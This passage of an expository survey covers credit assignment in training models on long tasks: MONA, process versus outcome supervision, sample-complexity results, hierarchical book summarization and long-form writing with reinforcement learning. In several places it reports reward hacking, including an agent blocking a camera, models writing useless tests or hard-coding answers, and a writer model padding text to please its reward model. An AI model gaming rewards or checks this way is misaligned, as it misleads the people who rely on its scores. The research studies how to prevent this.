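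With accurate approval and a horizon of one step, the agent did the task as intended, but with a long horizon it learned to block the camera. Noise in the approval made the one-step agent fail more often, so the agent needed a horizon of several steps to do well. Even with a lot of noise, at least one horizon length gave good performance without hacking. With no approval at all, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it hacked less than with very noisy approval.

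The main drawback of MONA is that the model learns only strategies the overseer can recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues cite move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which experts took for a blunder but which turned out to be brilliant. MONA would probably not have taught that move. In a novel, a model trained this way would learn to plant a locked drawer in chapter 3 only if the overseer could see its purpose at the time, perhaps from an outline. Ordinary reinforcement learning could reward the drawer after it mattered in chapter 40, by passing credit back to the earlier choice, just as it taught the programmer to write useless tests.

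MONA also doesn't prevent single-step hacks, such as writing a program that lists the expected answers to its tests. The model still has an incentive to persuade the overseer that a bad step is good. Each step must also be small enough for the overseer to evaluate. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, whose failures they considered detectable and not yet catastrophic.

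An overseer could make better forecasts by letting the model continue and observing the result, but this brings back the incentive to hack. In the extreme case, where approval is calculated from the real outcome, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a follow-up on the grid experiment, describes the choice between these extremes as an open problem.

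### Single replies and whole conversations

Conversations are a more practical test of whether judging the parts is enough. If a user asks for help with a speech, replying with a question about the audience may lead to a better speech in fewer turns, even though a complete draft may look better at first. A rater who sees only that reply has to predict how the conversation will go.

Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Preference Human Feedback*, collected preferences between complete conversations. They simulated lessons in which one language model teaches a topic to another. Teacher models trained on comparisons of whole lessons did better than those trained on comparisons of single turns.

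*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) scored each reply separately but based the score on what the reply was likely to lead to. A simulated user continued the conversation from that point, and the results determined the score. On tasks such as writing a document together, the trained model's work was on average 18.5% better than the baseline models'. In a study with 201 people, satisfaction rose by 17.6% and the time they spent fell by 10.4%.

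*CollabLLM* shows that a score for one part can carry information about the whole if it is based on a prediction of what follows. Here the prediction came from simulated outcomes, which Farquhar and colleagues warn can make hacking worthwhile again. A model trained this way could learn to steer the simulated user toward requests that are easy to satisfy, and a rater who saw each reply separately might not notice.

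## Learning from one verdict on the whole

A developer who doesn't trust forecasts can wait until a document is finished and collect one score for all of it. That score is then the only information available for credit assignment during training.

### Ten segments and one penalty

Suppose a model's ten-segment reports average 8 points, and one report scores 5 because its sixth segment is bad. The simplest training method subtracts the average from the score and applies the result, −3, to every segment. The model becomes less likely to write any of the ten segments again, including the nine good ones.

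Over many reports, these undeserved penalties average out. Suppose the model has two versions of each segment and picks one at random, and the worse version always lowers the report's score by 1 point. Reports with the worse sixth segment then score 1 point lower on average. The other nine segments also vary, which gives the scores a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A learner that compares the two averages needs about 144 reports to measure the 1-point difference with a standard error of 0.25 points, or about 1,600 if each report has a hundred segments. A rater who marked each segment could identify the bad ones in a single report.

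A better method needs far fewer reports. The score of a faultless report and the effects of the ten choices make eleven unknowns, and each report supplies one equation. If the scores are exact and the combinations vary enough, 11 reports are enough to solve for everything. Much of the apparent cost of a single score therefore comes from how the learner uses it. (A real model rarely writes the same segment twice, so a reward model would have to recognize that different segments share a fault.)

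### When quality is a sum

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, apply the same idea to reinforcement learning in general. They start with a fixed collection of trajectories, each with one total score. They fit a reward model that scores every step, so that the step scores add up as closely as possible to the recorded totals. They then add the model's step scores to the data, which can be passed to any algorithm that requires a score for each step.

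They proved that learning from totals needs at most polynomially more data than learning from step labels. The extra data grows no faster than some fixed power of the horizon, H, such as H² or H³, rather than doubling with every added step.

The proof assumes that the total is a sum of step scores, that each step's score depends only on the step and the state before it, and that the reward model can represent the true scores. It also assumes coverage, meaning that the data contains the states and steps of good trajectories often enough. Jia and colleagues showed that the data only needs to cover the individual steps, not complete good trajectories as researchers had worried. Complete good trajectories are much rarer. In the example above, the better version of any one segment appears in half the reports, but all ten better versions appear together in only one report out of 1,024.

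Coverage is hard for long texts. If the state is the whole text so far, the last chapter together with its state is the entire novel, so covering it still requires complete good novels in the data. A shorter state, such as a list of facts, is easier to cover, but then a chapter's score can't depend on anything missing from the list.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, worked out more exactly how many trajectories a learner needs. Each of the H steps earns between 0 and 1 point, so totals run from 0 to H. The acceptable shortfall, ε, is the number of points by which the trained policy's expected total may fall below the best policy's. With one label per trajectory and good coverage, a learner needs on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories, and no method can do better in the worst case. An earlier result puts the minimum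 with a label for every step at around H³/ε², so learning from one label per trajectory takes about H times as many trajectories.

The table sets ε to 1 point. Its last row is for tasks that succeed only if every step does.

| What the learner sees | Formula | H = 10 | H = 20 | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A label for every step, quality is a sum | H³/ε² | 1,000 | 8,000 | 8 times |
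| One label, quality is a sum | H⁴/ε² | 10,000 | 160,000 | 16 times |
| One label, every step must succeed | 2^H | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 1,024 times |

The formulas leave out constant factors, so only the increases are meaningful, and the counts are unsuitable for budgeting. The increases are smaller if the acceptable shortfall, ε, grows with the document's length. If ε is 10% of the maximum score, it is 1 for ten steps and 2 for twenty, so the requirement grows fourfold with one label for the whole document and twofold with step labels.

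The worst case in the proof also uses very crude labels. Each trajectory is randomly scored either 0 or the maximum, with the odds set so that the average score is correct. A judge who gives finer scores would supply more information per document.

Ren and Xie prove a similar guarantee for comparisons between whole trajectories, but it weakens as the range of possible total scores widens. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, more than 99.98% of raters choose the higher-scoring trajectory whether it leads by 9 points or 10, so their choices barely distinguish the two leads. Comparing documents of similar quality avoids this problem.

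A model that learns from its own attempts can choose what data to collect. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, proved that outcome labels can be enough here too, with a polynomial number of attempts. However, fitting a reward model first and then exploring with it can fail, because the policy may get stuck making attempts that teach it nothing new. Their algorithm instead fits the rewards and the value estimates together. They also showed that one verdict on the whole may not be enough even over a short horizon. In a two-step task they constructed, the number of outcome labels needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in the reward function, while the number of step labels needed grows only as about the square of the number of dimensions.

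### When every step has to succeed

The last row of the table describes something like a combination lock. Each step offers two actions, one of them right, and the verdict is a success only if all H actions are right. Ren and Xie assume the data comes from random guesses. With ten steps, a failure rules out one of 1,024 combinations. With twenty, 100,000 attempts have only a 9% chance of including a success. A learner with step labels could work out the whole combination from one attempt.

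Every action in this example is well covered, since each appears in half the attempts. Learning is difficult because the verdict is the same for an attempt with one mistake as for an attempt with ten. According to the proof, a learner that must have at least an 87.5% chance of success, whatever the combination, needs at least 256 attempts for ten steps and 262,144 for twenty.

A capable model does much better than a coin flip at each step. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, independently, it completes ten steps 60% of the time and twenty steps 36% of the time, so verdicts on its attempts are informative. At a hundred steps it succeeds 0.6% of the time, and most batches of attempts contain only failures. The number of attempts needed for one success still grows exponentially with length, but for a better model this becomes a problem only on longer tasks.

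Ren and Xie also identify rules for combining step scores, between a plain sum and all-or-nothing success, that a learner can handle with a polynomial number of trajectories. Roughly, the condition is that a difference in the step scores remains detectable in the overall score.

### What coherence resembles

A proof is close to the all-or-nothing case, because one invalid step can leave the conclusion unproved. A novel usually isn't, because most readers will forgive a small inconsistency, such as a change in a character's eye color. They may not forgive a detective story in which the murderer's alibi contradicts the solution.

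The choice of score can make the problem easier or harder. When GPT-5.6 Luna wrote with a list of facts as its memory, Wan and Chen's judge reported contradictions at a rate equal to about 70 in a 100,000-word novel. If a developer passed only novels without contradictions, almost every novel would fail, and training would have few or no successes to learn from. A count of contradictions, weighted by how much each one matters, would still distinguish a novel with 50 from one with 90.

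Even a graded score may not be a sum over steps, because a contradiction belongs to a pair of passages. Take two versions of the first sentence of Ana's story and two of the last, and give a story 1 point if it is consistent:

| | Ana calls her mother | Ana calls her brother |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Her brother died before she was born | 1 | 0 |
| Her brother is alive | 1 | 1 |

Changing "mother" to "brother" lowers the total by a point in the top row but doesn't change it in the bottom row. If the total were the sum of a score for each sentence, the change would have the same effect in both rows. No pair of independent sentence scores can therefore produce this table, however many stories the learner sees. There is also no fact about which sentence is at fault, since changing either one repairs the story.

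The total is again a sum of sentence scores if the last sentence's score may depend on the first sentence. The penalty for a conflict then falls on the later passage, and the learner needs data that covers the combination as well as each sentence. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the length, from 45 for ten segments to 1,770 for sixty chapters. This is much slower growth than 2^H, which gives some hope of learning consistency from whole-document scores. But each pair of chapters can conflict in many ways, and some qualities involve more than two passages. A clue may need an introduction, a reminder and a resolution, and slow pacing can involve the entire book.

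### Labeling every few steps

*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) compares reasoning models to production lines, where a test of the finished product may not reveal which of a hundred stages caused a defect. Later stages can repair or hide an early fault, so that products with and without it look alike. Emadi uses η for the largest share of the statistical difference between a good and a bad step that can survive each later step. After d more steps, at most η^d of the difference remains, and the number of outcomes needed to detect it grows like 1/η^d. Besides judging the final outcome, a developer can collect a few labels at intermediate steps.

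In one of Emadi's examples, a million outcomes can be used to judge the quality of steps up to 110 steps before the end if η is 0.9, but only up to 32 if η is 0.7. Doubling the number of outcomes extends the 110-step range by fewer than seven steps. Repeated attempts from the same starting point may add even less, because they tend to succeed or fail together. On grade-school math problems, 16 attempts provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones.

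Labeling every k-th step shortens the distance because each check has to detect only the faults since the previous one. If k is 1, the learner gets a label for nearly every step, and if k is at least H, it gets only the outcome. When the signal fades at a constant rate, even spacing is best because it minimizes the longest gap. Four evenly spaced checks in a 100-step task leave gaps of 20 steps. At η = 0.9, about 12% of the difference remains after 20 steps and 0.003% after 100, so the checks reduce the minimum number of samples by a factor of about 4,600.

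Emadi tested the spacing of three checks in a 20-step simulation. The worst-case error was 0.41 with even spacing, compared with 0.69 to 0.77 when the checks came early, late or at random. To keep the number of samples from growing exponentially, the number of checks has to grow almost in proportion to the task's length H, at least as fast as H/log H.

The fading signal is a bigger problem for some tasks than for others. A judge can reread the second chapter of a finished novel, so the evidence of an early fault doesn't have to fade. Fading matters more when the judge sees only a final result, such as the answer to a mathematics problem.

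Intermediate checks may still be worthwhile for novels because they add little work. A rater who is reading all sixty chapters anyway could pause every ten chapters to score the book so far. If the score drops between chapters 20 and 30, those ten chapters probably contain the fault, or at least the later half of a contradiction. But the rater may mark the book down for a loose end that chapter 55 ties up. Emadi notes that a proof step can also look irregular and turn out to be valid in context. In such cases, only a final check of the whole sequence can establish validity.

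The developer also has to decide how to combine step labels. A model that gets each of 100 steps right 99% of the time averages 99 correct steps, but gets all 100 right only 37% of the time. Training on the number of correct steps therefore gives this model a nearly perfect score, even though it usually fails the whole task. Training on whether every step is correct gives a weak signal at first. At 95% accuracy per step, that signal is only 0.6% as strong as the signal from counting correct steps. Emadi suggests starting with the count and shifting toward complete success as the model improves.

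Even perfect marks for every step don't guarantee a correct whole. Emadi used an automatic check of the calculations to score the steps in 50 solutions to mathematics problems. Eight solutions reached a wrong answer even though the check approved at least 80% of their steps, and in six of those it approved every step. The check couldn't detect errors in how a solution set up the problem. The sample is small and the check was crude, but these solutions fail in the same way as Ana's story.

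### Early experiments with mathematics

Researchers could easily compare outcome and process feedback on mathematics problems, because a program can check the final answer. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) ran the first comprehensive comparison in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, using a 70-billion-parameter model and grade-school word problems.

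For outcome feedback, the model generated many solutions and trained on those that reached the right answer. For process feedback, it learned to imitate people's step-by-step solutions. The researchers also trained two reward models, one on final answers and the other on human labels marking the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. At test time, the system generated 96 solutions and chose one either by majority vote on the answer or using a reward model.

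| Training | How the system chose a solution | Wrong final answers | Faulty steps among correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final answers only | majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
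| Outcome reward model, no human solutions | outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |

The last column gives the percentage of correct-answer solutions that contained at least one wrong step. Outcome feedback produced nearly as many correct answers as human solutions did, but its reasoning was worse. It used 1 to 4 tokens of human-supplied labels per question instead of hundreds. One solution claimed that "there are 2 days in a day" and still arrived at the right number of face masks. The step-error rates are noisy because raters often disagreed. For the first row, the rate was 7.9% if both raters had to find an error and 31.7% if one was enough.

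The outcome reward model was trained on final-answer labels, but its predictions agreed with human step labels more often (85% of the time) than with the final-answer labels (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer. Training the policy on this model's scores, rather than directly on final answers, cut the rate of faulty reasoning from 12.4% to 5.5%.

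They warned against generalizing from this result. A wrong step in mathematics usually leads to a wrong answer, but in other fields bad behavior can improve the outcome score, for example if a model manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied. The labeled solutions also averaged only about six steps, so the experiment provides little evidence about tasks with hundreds of steps.

Lightman and colleagues published *Let's Verify Step by Step* in 2023, and Emadi cites it as evidence that step labels substantially improve mathematical reasoning. Human step labels are expensive, but later researchers found ways to produce them automatically, such as continuing a solution many times from a given step and counting how often it reaches the right answer. Jia and colleagues proved that the advantage under any policy, not only the best one, can serve as a step reward without changing which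 policy is best. Using the expected result after each step instead can lead to a worse policy. Jia and colleagues also point to recent successes in training directly on outcomes, and suggest that any remaining gap between outcome and step training probably comes from the algorithms.

Other theoretical work still finds that learning from outcome labels takes substantially more examples than learning from step labels in some settings. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) concludes that a model learning to check n-step reasoning needs about n/log n times as many examples with outcome labels, provided the steps aren't redundant. It reports a measured ratio of 6.7 for 20-step chains.

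*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers an explanation of how outcomes can teach a model about steps. Suppose the model can't guess the outcome by a shortcut, it learns to predict the outcome accurately, and the outcome depends closely on whether the steps are correct. Then the model's reasoning must contain information about the steps. The effect weakens when any of these conditions fails. The last condition can easily fail for a rating of a whole novel, because readers overlook many contradictions.

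## Summarizing books from ratings of small summaries

OpenAI's book-summary project used only judgments of small pieces of work during training. People who had read the whole books rated the results only in the final test, so the project shows how far feedback on parts can improve a whole. *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) presents the project as a trial for the wider problem that people will find it harder to evaluate models' work as models take on harder tasks. OpenAI's approach was to have models help with the evaluation.

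### From 200 passages to one summary

Wu and colleagues used a fixed program to cut each book into passages, which the model summarized in stages. A typical book required about 224 tasks:

| Level | What the model summarized | Maximum length of a summary | Tasks per book |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | about 600 tokens of the book | 128 tokens | about 200 |
| 1 | 10 to 13 summaries of passages | 192 tokens | about 20 |
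| 2 | up to 8 summaries from level 1 | 384 tokens | about 3 |
| 3 | the summaries from level 2 | 384 tokens | 1 |

Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books* illustrates this process with *Romeo and Juliet*. The play's 25,433 words became 72 summaries totaling 5,809 words, then 7 summaries totaling 692 words, and finally one summary of 116 words.

Along with each input, the model read earlier summaries from the same level. Everything had to fit into 2,048 tokens, so the program dropped the oldest summaries first. A 600-token passage and its own summary left room for about ten full-length earlier summaries. Deep in a book, the context for a passage therefore covered only about the previous 5% of the text.

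### What the labelers judged

Labelers wrote example summaries for the model to imitate, then compared summaries that it wrote. They checked whether each summary covered the important information, was accurate, and made sense on its own. At higher levels, they also preferred larger themes to lists of events. They judged how well each summary used its length, so the model couldn't get better ratings simply by writing more.

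Labelers compared each summary only with its direct input. Above level 0, that input consisted of other summaries, so a summary that repeated an earlier mistake counted as accurate. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter shows that he is inviting her to dance, but the model was given only the passage and wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". At the next level, a labeler following the instructions would have preferred a summary that kept the marriage proposal over one that corrected the mistake.

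Training began with the opening passages of each book, because later tasks depended on reasonable summaries of earlier text. The researchers then added the first level-1 task, which combined the summaries of those 10 to 13 passages. They called these tasks the first subtree, which covers about 6% of a typical book and includes nothing above level 1. In the last phase, they trained on tasks from the full tree.

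### Results on 40 new books

For the final test, the researchers chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the website Goodreads, which were too recent to be in the model's training data. Two labelers read each book and wrote a summary. They then rated the models' summaries and each other's on a scale from 1 to 7.

More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, which OpenAI describes as similar to the average human summary, and more than 15% scored 5. Each model wrote three summaries per book, or 120 in total, so 5% is only six summaries. On average, the model's summaries were much worse than people's.

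Feedback on small summaries improved the summaries of full books. The largest model did significantly better after reinforcement learning from comparisons than after only imitating human summaries, though part of this gain may come from the extra data it received. In a fairer test, the researchers trained a smaller model to summarize opening passages. With 10,000 human summaries and about 10,000 comparisons, it significantly outperformed a version trained on 20,000 human summaries. With half as much data of each kind, the two methods performed about equally well.

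Training on just the first subtree worked about as well as training on the full tree. The first-subtree model scored slightly higher on two automatic tests. On BookSum, a public set of book summaries, it scored 43.2 for word overlap with reference summaries, against the full-tree model's 41.5. When another model used the summaries to answer questions about books and films, its answers scored 21.6 with the first-subtree model's summaries and 21.0 with the full-tree model's.

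### What the summaries lacked

Many summaries read like lists of events. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. The model also mixed up characters and had trouble with flashbacks.

A summary of the novel *In an Instant* contains the same kind of contradiction as Ana's story. In the summary, a girl called Mo dies in a crash but later notices her mother standing alone at a wedding and sends someone over to dance with her. In the novel, Finn dies and watches the survivors as a ghost, and her best friend Mo survives. The summary scored 2 out of 7.

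Whole-book summaries received much lower ratings than the summaries at any single level, because errors accumulated from one level to the next. In a typical book, a fact must pass through four rounds of summarizing to reach the final summary. If each round preserves it correctly 90% of the time, it appears correctly in the final summary only 66% of the time.

### Why training at higher levels didn't help

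A labeler can recognize a list-like summary without reading the book, so more training at the top level should in theory have fixed this fault. But the last of the large full-tree models was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues suggest several possible reasons.

Labelers' choices were noisier at higher levels, where they had to work from less coherent summaries. Each round of training also changed how the model summarized passages, so the inputs to its higher-level tasks no longer looked like the ones it had trained on.

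The mix of tasks may have been wrong too. Only about a third of the tasks in full-tree reinforcement learning were summaries of passages, compared with about 89% of the tasks in summarizing a book. The best full-tree model was better than the first-subtree model at higher levels but worse at lower ones, and the two did about equally well on whole books. Higher-level feedback therefore improved the tasks it targeted but made the lower-level summaries they depended on worse.

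This doesn't explain the last full-tree model, which was worse at every level. The researchers had done little tuning of their largest models because of the cost, and they couldn't rule out a software bug or chance variation between training runs.

### Did local training teach the whole?

Feedback on the opening 6% of each book was enough to produce a model that could summarize entire books. This first-subtree result is weaker evidence for training on parts than it looks, because the researchers had designed the tasks to be almost identical at every level. The model always read a page or two of text and wrote a short summary, so it had to apply a skill it already had to new inputs, which is easier than learning to plan a long work. The full-tree model was also a weak baseline, since its training had gone badly.

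Summarizing a novel is also easier than writing one because the plot already exists and is usually consistent, so the model only has to preserve it. The final summary is at most 384 tokens long, and a reader can check it for contradictions in a minute or two.

Most of what the summaries lacked concerned the book as a whole. Wu and colleagues give the example of resentment that builds through small details across a book, none of which is important enough to include in a chapter summary. A labeler judging one passage has no reason to reward the model for keeping such a detail. If the model leaves it out, labelers judging higher-level summaries never see it.

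Passing rewards down from the finished summary might teach the model to keep such details, but it also risks rewarding invented ones. *MaxIM* (2026), a paper on training models to keep running summaries, proves that a model rewarded only for its summary's later usefulness can succeed by making up plausible text. When summarizing a mystery, for example, it might report that the butler acted suspiciously, because butlers are often guilty. The paper proposes also rewarding summaries that depend closely on the previous summary and the new text.

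Changing the rewards wouldn't fix the marriage proposal, because the model didn't have the rest of the chapter. It needed more of the book.

### Which tasks can be divided

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, separate three sources of loss when models divide a long text among themselves. Some information is lost because no part contains it, some because models make mistakes on their parts, and some because the final model combines the results badly. The share of the ideal score that remains is the product of three ratios:

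share kept = share after dividing × share after local work × share after merging

If each ratio is 0.9, the system keeps 73% of the ideal score. Better models can raise the last two ratios, but the first depends on what each part has to report.

Suppose several models each search one part of a long list, and a final model uses their reports to find the list's second-smallest number. Each model should report the two smallest numbers it finds, because the two smallest in the whole list could be in the same part. The final model can then find the answer. For a novel, nobody can specify so exactly what the summary of each part should include, because the importance of a detail may depend on later chapters.

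On texts of 128,000 tokens, Xu and colleagues found that dividing the work helped models from 2024 summarize and answer questions. It did not help them infer characters from dialogue, because the clues were spread too widely. Letting neighboring parts overlap by 1,000 tokens made little difference overall.

Wu and colleagues suggested that a model could learn to divide the task itself. Later systems let models do this, with mixed results. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) reproduced one such method and found that accuracy fell when subtasks could create subtasks of their own. In one case, a model spent over 12 minutes on a question about how often two labels appeared. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) points out that dividing the work lets the system discard the reasoning behind a subtask once it has an answer, so mistakes in that reasoning can't confuse the rest of the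 work. A wrong answer can still cause confusion, as the marriage proposal did.

### Going back to the original text

Wu and colleagues would have liked labelers to be able to consult the original text. A top-level rating would then have measured the quality of the book summary itself. The closest later test gave the original text to the model instead of to labelers.

*Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (Ou and Lapata, 2025) used Llama 3.1 models to summarize 194 recent books in the same level-by-level way. In one version, the model received key sentences from the book along with the summaries it had to merge. In another, it received the sentences instead of the summaries. The researchers scored each summary by how well its facts matched those in an expert's summary.

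| What the 70-billion-parameter model merged | Match with expert's facts, 194 books | Correct claims, one novel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries only | 42.2 | 59.1% |
| Summaries and key sentences | 45.6 | 72.7% |
| Key sentences only | 23.5 | 48.8% |

Sentences from the book helped when added to the summaries, but not when they replaced the summaries. Without the summaries, the model tended to dwell on minor details such as casual conversation. Labelers who consult the original might likewise do best if they keep the summaries as a guide, although this experiment did not test labelers.

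Checking only whether a summary agrees with the source can favor the wrong version. A version that merged passages the model had cited scored highest for agreement with the book, at 78.4, compared with 57.8 for merging summaries alone, but lowest for matching the expert's facts, at 21.8. Using agreement with the source as the only reward would train a model to write accurate sentences that miss most of the plot.

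### Merging summaries or updating one

In *BooookScore*, Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) prompted existing models to follow the OpenAI method, with no further training. They compared it with incremental updating, in which the model reads a book in order and revises one running summary. They had GPT-4 summarize 100 recent books with each method, and annotators who had not read the books marked anything confusing in the summaries.

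| Type of error | Merging, errors per 100 sentences | Updating, errors per 100 sentences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing detail about a person or thing | 3.71 | 7.30 |
| Missing detail about an event | 2.27 | 4.25 |
| Missing cause or motive | 1.21 | 2.75 |
| Sudden jump in time or perspective | 1.56 | 2.23 |
| Irrelevant detail | 1.03 | 1.42 |
| Repetition | 1.18 | 2.12 |
| Unclear or incorrect language | 0.71 | 0.82 |
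| Inconsistency | 1.03 | 0.97 |

Merging reduced every type of error except inconsistency. In one inconsistent summary, a man called Proctor marries his brother to Cynthia, their mother.

Updating a summary works better with fewer revisions. On an automatic measure of the share of sentences without errors, Claude 2 scored 78.6 when it updated its summary every 2,048 tokens and 90.9 when it did so every 88,000 tokens. The longer interval divides a book of average length into about 3 chunks instead of 93. *ConCise* (2026), which studies systems that answer questions through repeated searches, gives a mathematical reason to expect this benefit. If a fact never appears in the input again, each rewrite can preserve or lose information about it but can't recover it. At 99% retention per rewrite, a fact from the first chunk would survive 92 more rewrites only 40% of the time.

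Annotators preferred the merged summaries overall by 54% to 44%, but they preferred the level of detail in the updated ones by 83% to 11%. They couldn't judge accuracy, so a clear summary of events that never happened would have received a perfect coherence score.

### Models that can read most or all of a book

In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) measured the accuracy of summaries of 26 recent books by hiring 14 people who had already read the books for pleasure. These readers checked 3,158 claims from the summaries and commented on what each summary had left out. All the models used merging, but some could take in nearly a whole book at once.

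| Model | Tokens per part | Accurate claims | Summaries criticized for omissions | Summaries criticized for chronology |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 90.9% | 52.0% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 77.6% | 80.8% | 36.0% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78.2% | 65.4% | 46.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 71.5% | 84.6% | 50.0% |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 68.7% | 65.4% | 61.5% |

The two models given the book in large parts made fewer chronological mistakes. But GPT-4 Turbo was no more accurate than GPT-4, and readers criticized more of its summaries for omissions. Giving a model more of the book at once was evidently not enough to produce a good summary.

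It also changed which parts of the book the model emphasized. Labelers in the OpenAI project complained that summaries focused too much on earlier material, while at least 20% of those by Claude 3 Opus overemphasized the ending. In *Attention Flows*, Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) compared Wikipedia's plot summaries of 150 novels with summaries by nine newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and matched each sentence to the chapters it described. The models still gave more space to endings than the human writers did.

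Tests on famous novels can overstate how well a model reads, because it may already know the plot. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, compared summaries written from the full text with summaries written from memory. Those written from the full text were generally more detailed, but for some books the summaries from memory scored higher.

A model that can read a whole book could also rate summaries of it, which would make whole-book feedback much cheaper. In 2024, models did this poorly. Kim and colleagues tested how well models identified false claims, using a score that penalizes both missed errors and false alarms. Claude 3 Opus scored 58 out of 100 when given the entire book. GPT-4 Turbo scored 39 with the entire book and 26 with only the passages that human readers had cited as evidence. Half of the false claims required indirect reasoning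 to refute. One annotator said that for claims about an author's style or intent, the only accurate citation would be the whole book.

*LongNovel* (2026) reports that newer models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, still have difficulty finding false statements in summaries. Its tests use texts of 16,000 to 100,000 tokens, and checking a summary often requires evidence from several chapters. Human annotators agreed closely on which summaries contained errors (a score of 0.902), but they had the advantage of seeing a false summary next to a sound one.

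## Training long-form writers with rewards for segments, chapters and whole documents

OpenAI's summarizer never wrote more than 384 tokens at a time. Later experiments trained models that write thousands of words, with rewards for anything from one section to the finished text. The ideal comparison would change only the amount of text each score covers and keep the model, prompts and judge the same. *Breaking the Long Horizon* comes closest, but like most of these experiments, it measures general quality and doesn't score global coherence separately.

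A general quality score is a poor substitute for a measure of coherence. Wan and Chen measured both quality and contradictions in stories of about 10,000 words written by GPT-5.6 Luna. Stories written in a single call had 20% more contradictions than stories written chapter by chapter with a running summary, but both averaged 9.23 out of 10 on WritingBench, a common test in which a model draws up five criteria for each prompt and scores the text against them. Coherence may be one of the five, but averaging the scores can easily hide differences in it.

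### One score for a finished text

In *LongWriter-Zero*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to write up to 14,000 tokens by scoring only its finished texts. The model had no example texts to imitate before reinforcement learning began.

The training algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several texts for the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each text's score with the average for the group:

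advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

If four texts score 8, 6, 6 and 4, their advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the first text more likely and the last one less likely. Every token in a text gets the same advantage, even if some pages are better than others.

The researchers combined three scores with equal weight. The length score was based on a target range for each prompt, such as 2,700 to 3,300 words for a 3,000-word essay. A text half as long as the minimum got half the points. For writing quality, they trained a reward model on people's choices between texts. It gave a single score for fluency, coherence and helpfulness. The format score rewarded answers in the required layout and penalized repetition.

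They also compared versions with and without a stage in which the model plans the structure before writing. For the final version, they first continued the model's pretraining on 30 billion tokens, mostly from books.

| Training | WritingBench (out of 10) | Arena-Write rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitating example texts | 8.08 | 964 |
| Reinforcement learning, no planning | 8.04 | 668 |
| Reinforcement learning with planning | 8.12 | 1,221 |
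| Extra pretraining, then reinforcement learning with planning | 8.69 | 1,447 |

The researchers' own test, Arena-Write, rates a model by its wins and losses against six others. Reinforcement learning did worse than imitation on this test without planning, but did much better when the model planned. Scoring the whole text is a suitable way to train planning, because the plan affects everything that follows and training can attribute the score to it.

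The researchers built their reward model from Qwen2.5-72B, which also produced the Arena-Write ratings, so the ratings and the reward model may favor the same kinds of writing. GPT-4.1, a more independent judge, compared LongWriter-Zero with six strong models on about 200 other prompts. With ties counted as half a win, LongWriter-Zero won at least 62% of the time against each model. Human judges also favored it over the two models they compared it with.

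None of this shows that distant parts of the texts agreed. The judge's instructions for Arena-Write mention relevance, fluency, originality, detail and consistent style, but not contradictions. Only 40% of the prompts call for more than 2,000 words. *LongWriter-Zero* reports a score of 84.2 for "long-horizon structure" on another test, LongBench-Write, but *LongDPO* (Ping, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the same measure as how closely a text's length matches the requested length.

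The model also learned to exploit its rewards. It opened texts with stock phrases such as "Early morning", inserted impressive words that the reward model scored highly, and reached the required length by repeating passages with small changes. Stronger checks for repetition reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Someone reading a single page would miss the repetition, but the reward model had the whole text as input and still gave it a good score.

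In *Writing-RL*, Lei and colleagues also scored whole texts, but they had a judge compare the model's text with a reference text for the same prompt. The model got 1 point for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Each time it won, a better reference replaced the old one. Judges tend to favor whichever text comes first, so the researchers always put the model's text second to make winning harder.

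The starting models had already learned to imitate good writing. Training on comparisons then raised the average score across three writing tests from 82.2 to 84.5 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 84.0 to 87.3 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Further imitation training on the reference texts from the same dataset left the averages almost unchanged, at 82.0 and 84.1, so the benefit came from the comparisons and not simply from access to better texts.

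The references had to be ones the model could sometimes beat. When the Qwen model competed against the best available references from the start of training, its WritingBench score fell from 83.7 to 82.5. It won too rarely to learn much. A learner that passes only by writing a perfect novel faces the same difficulty.

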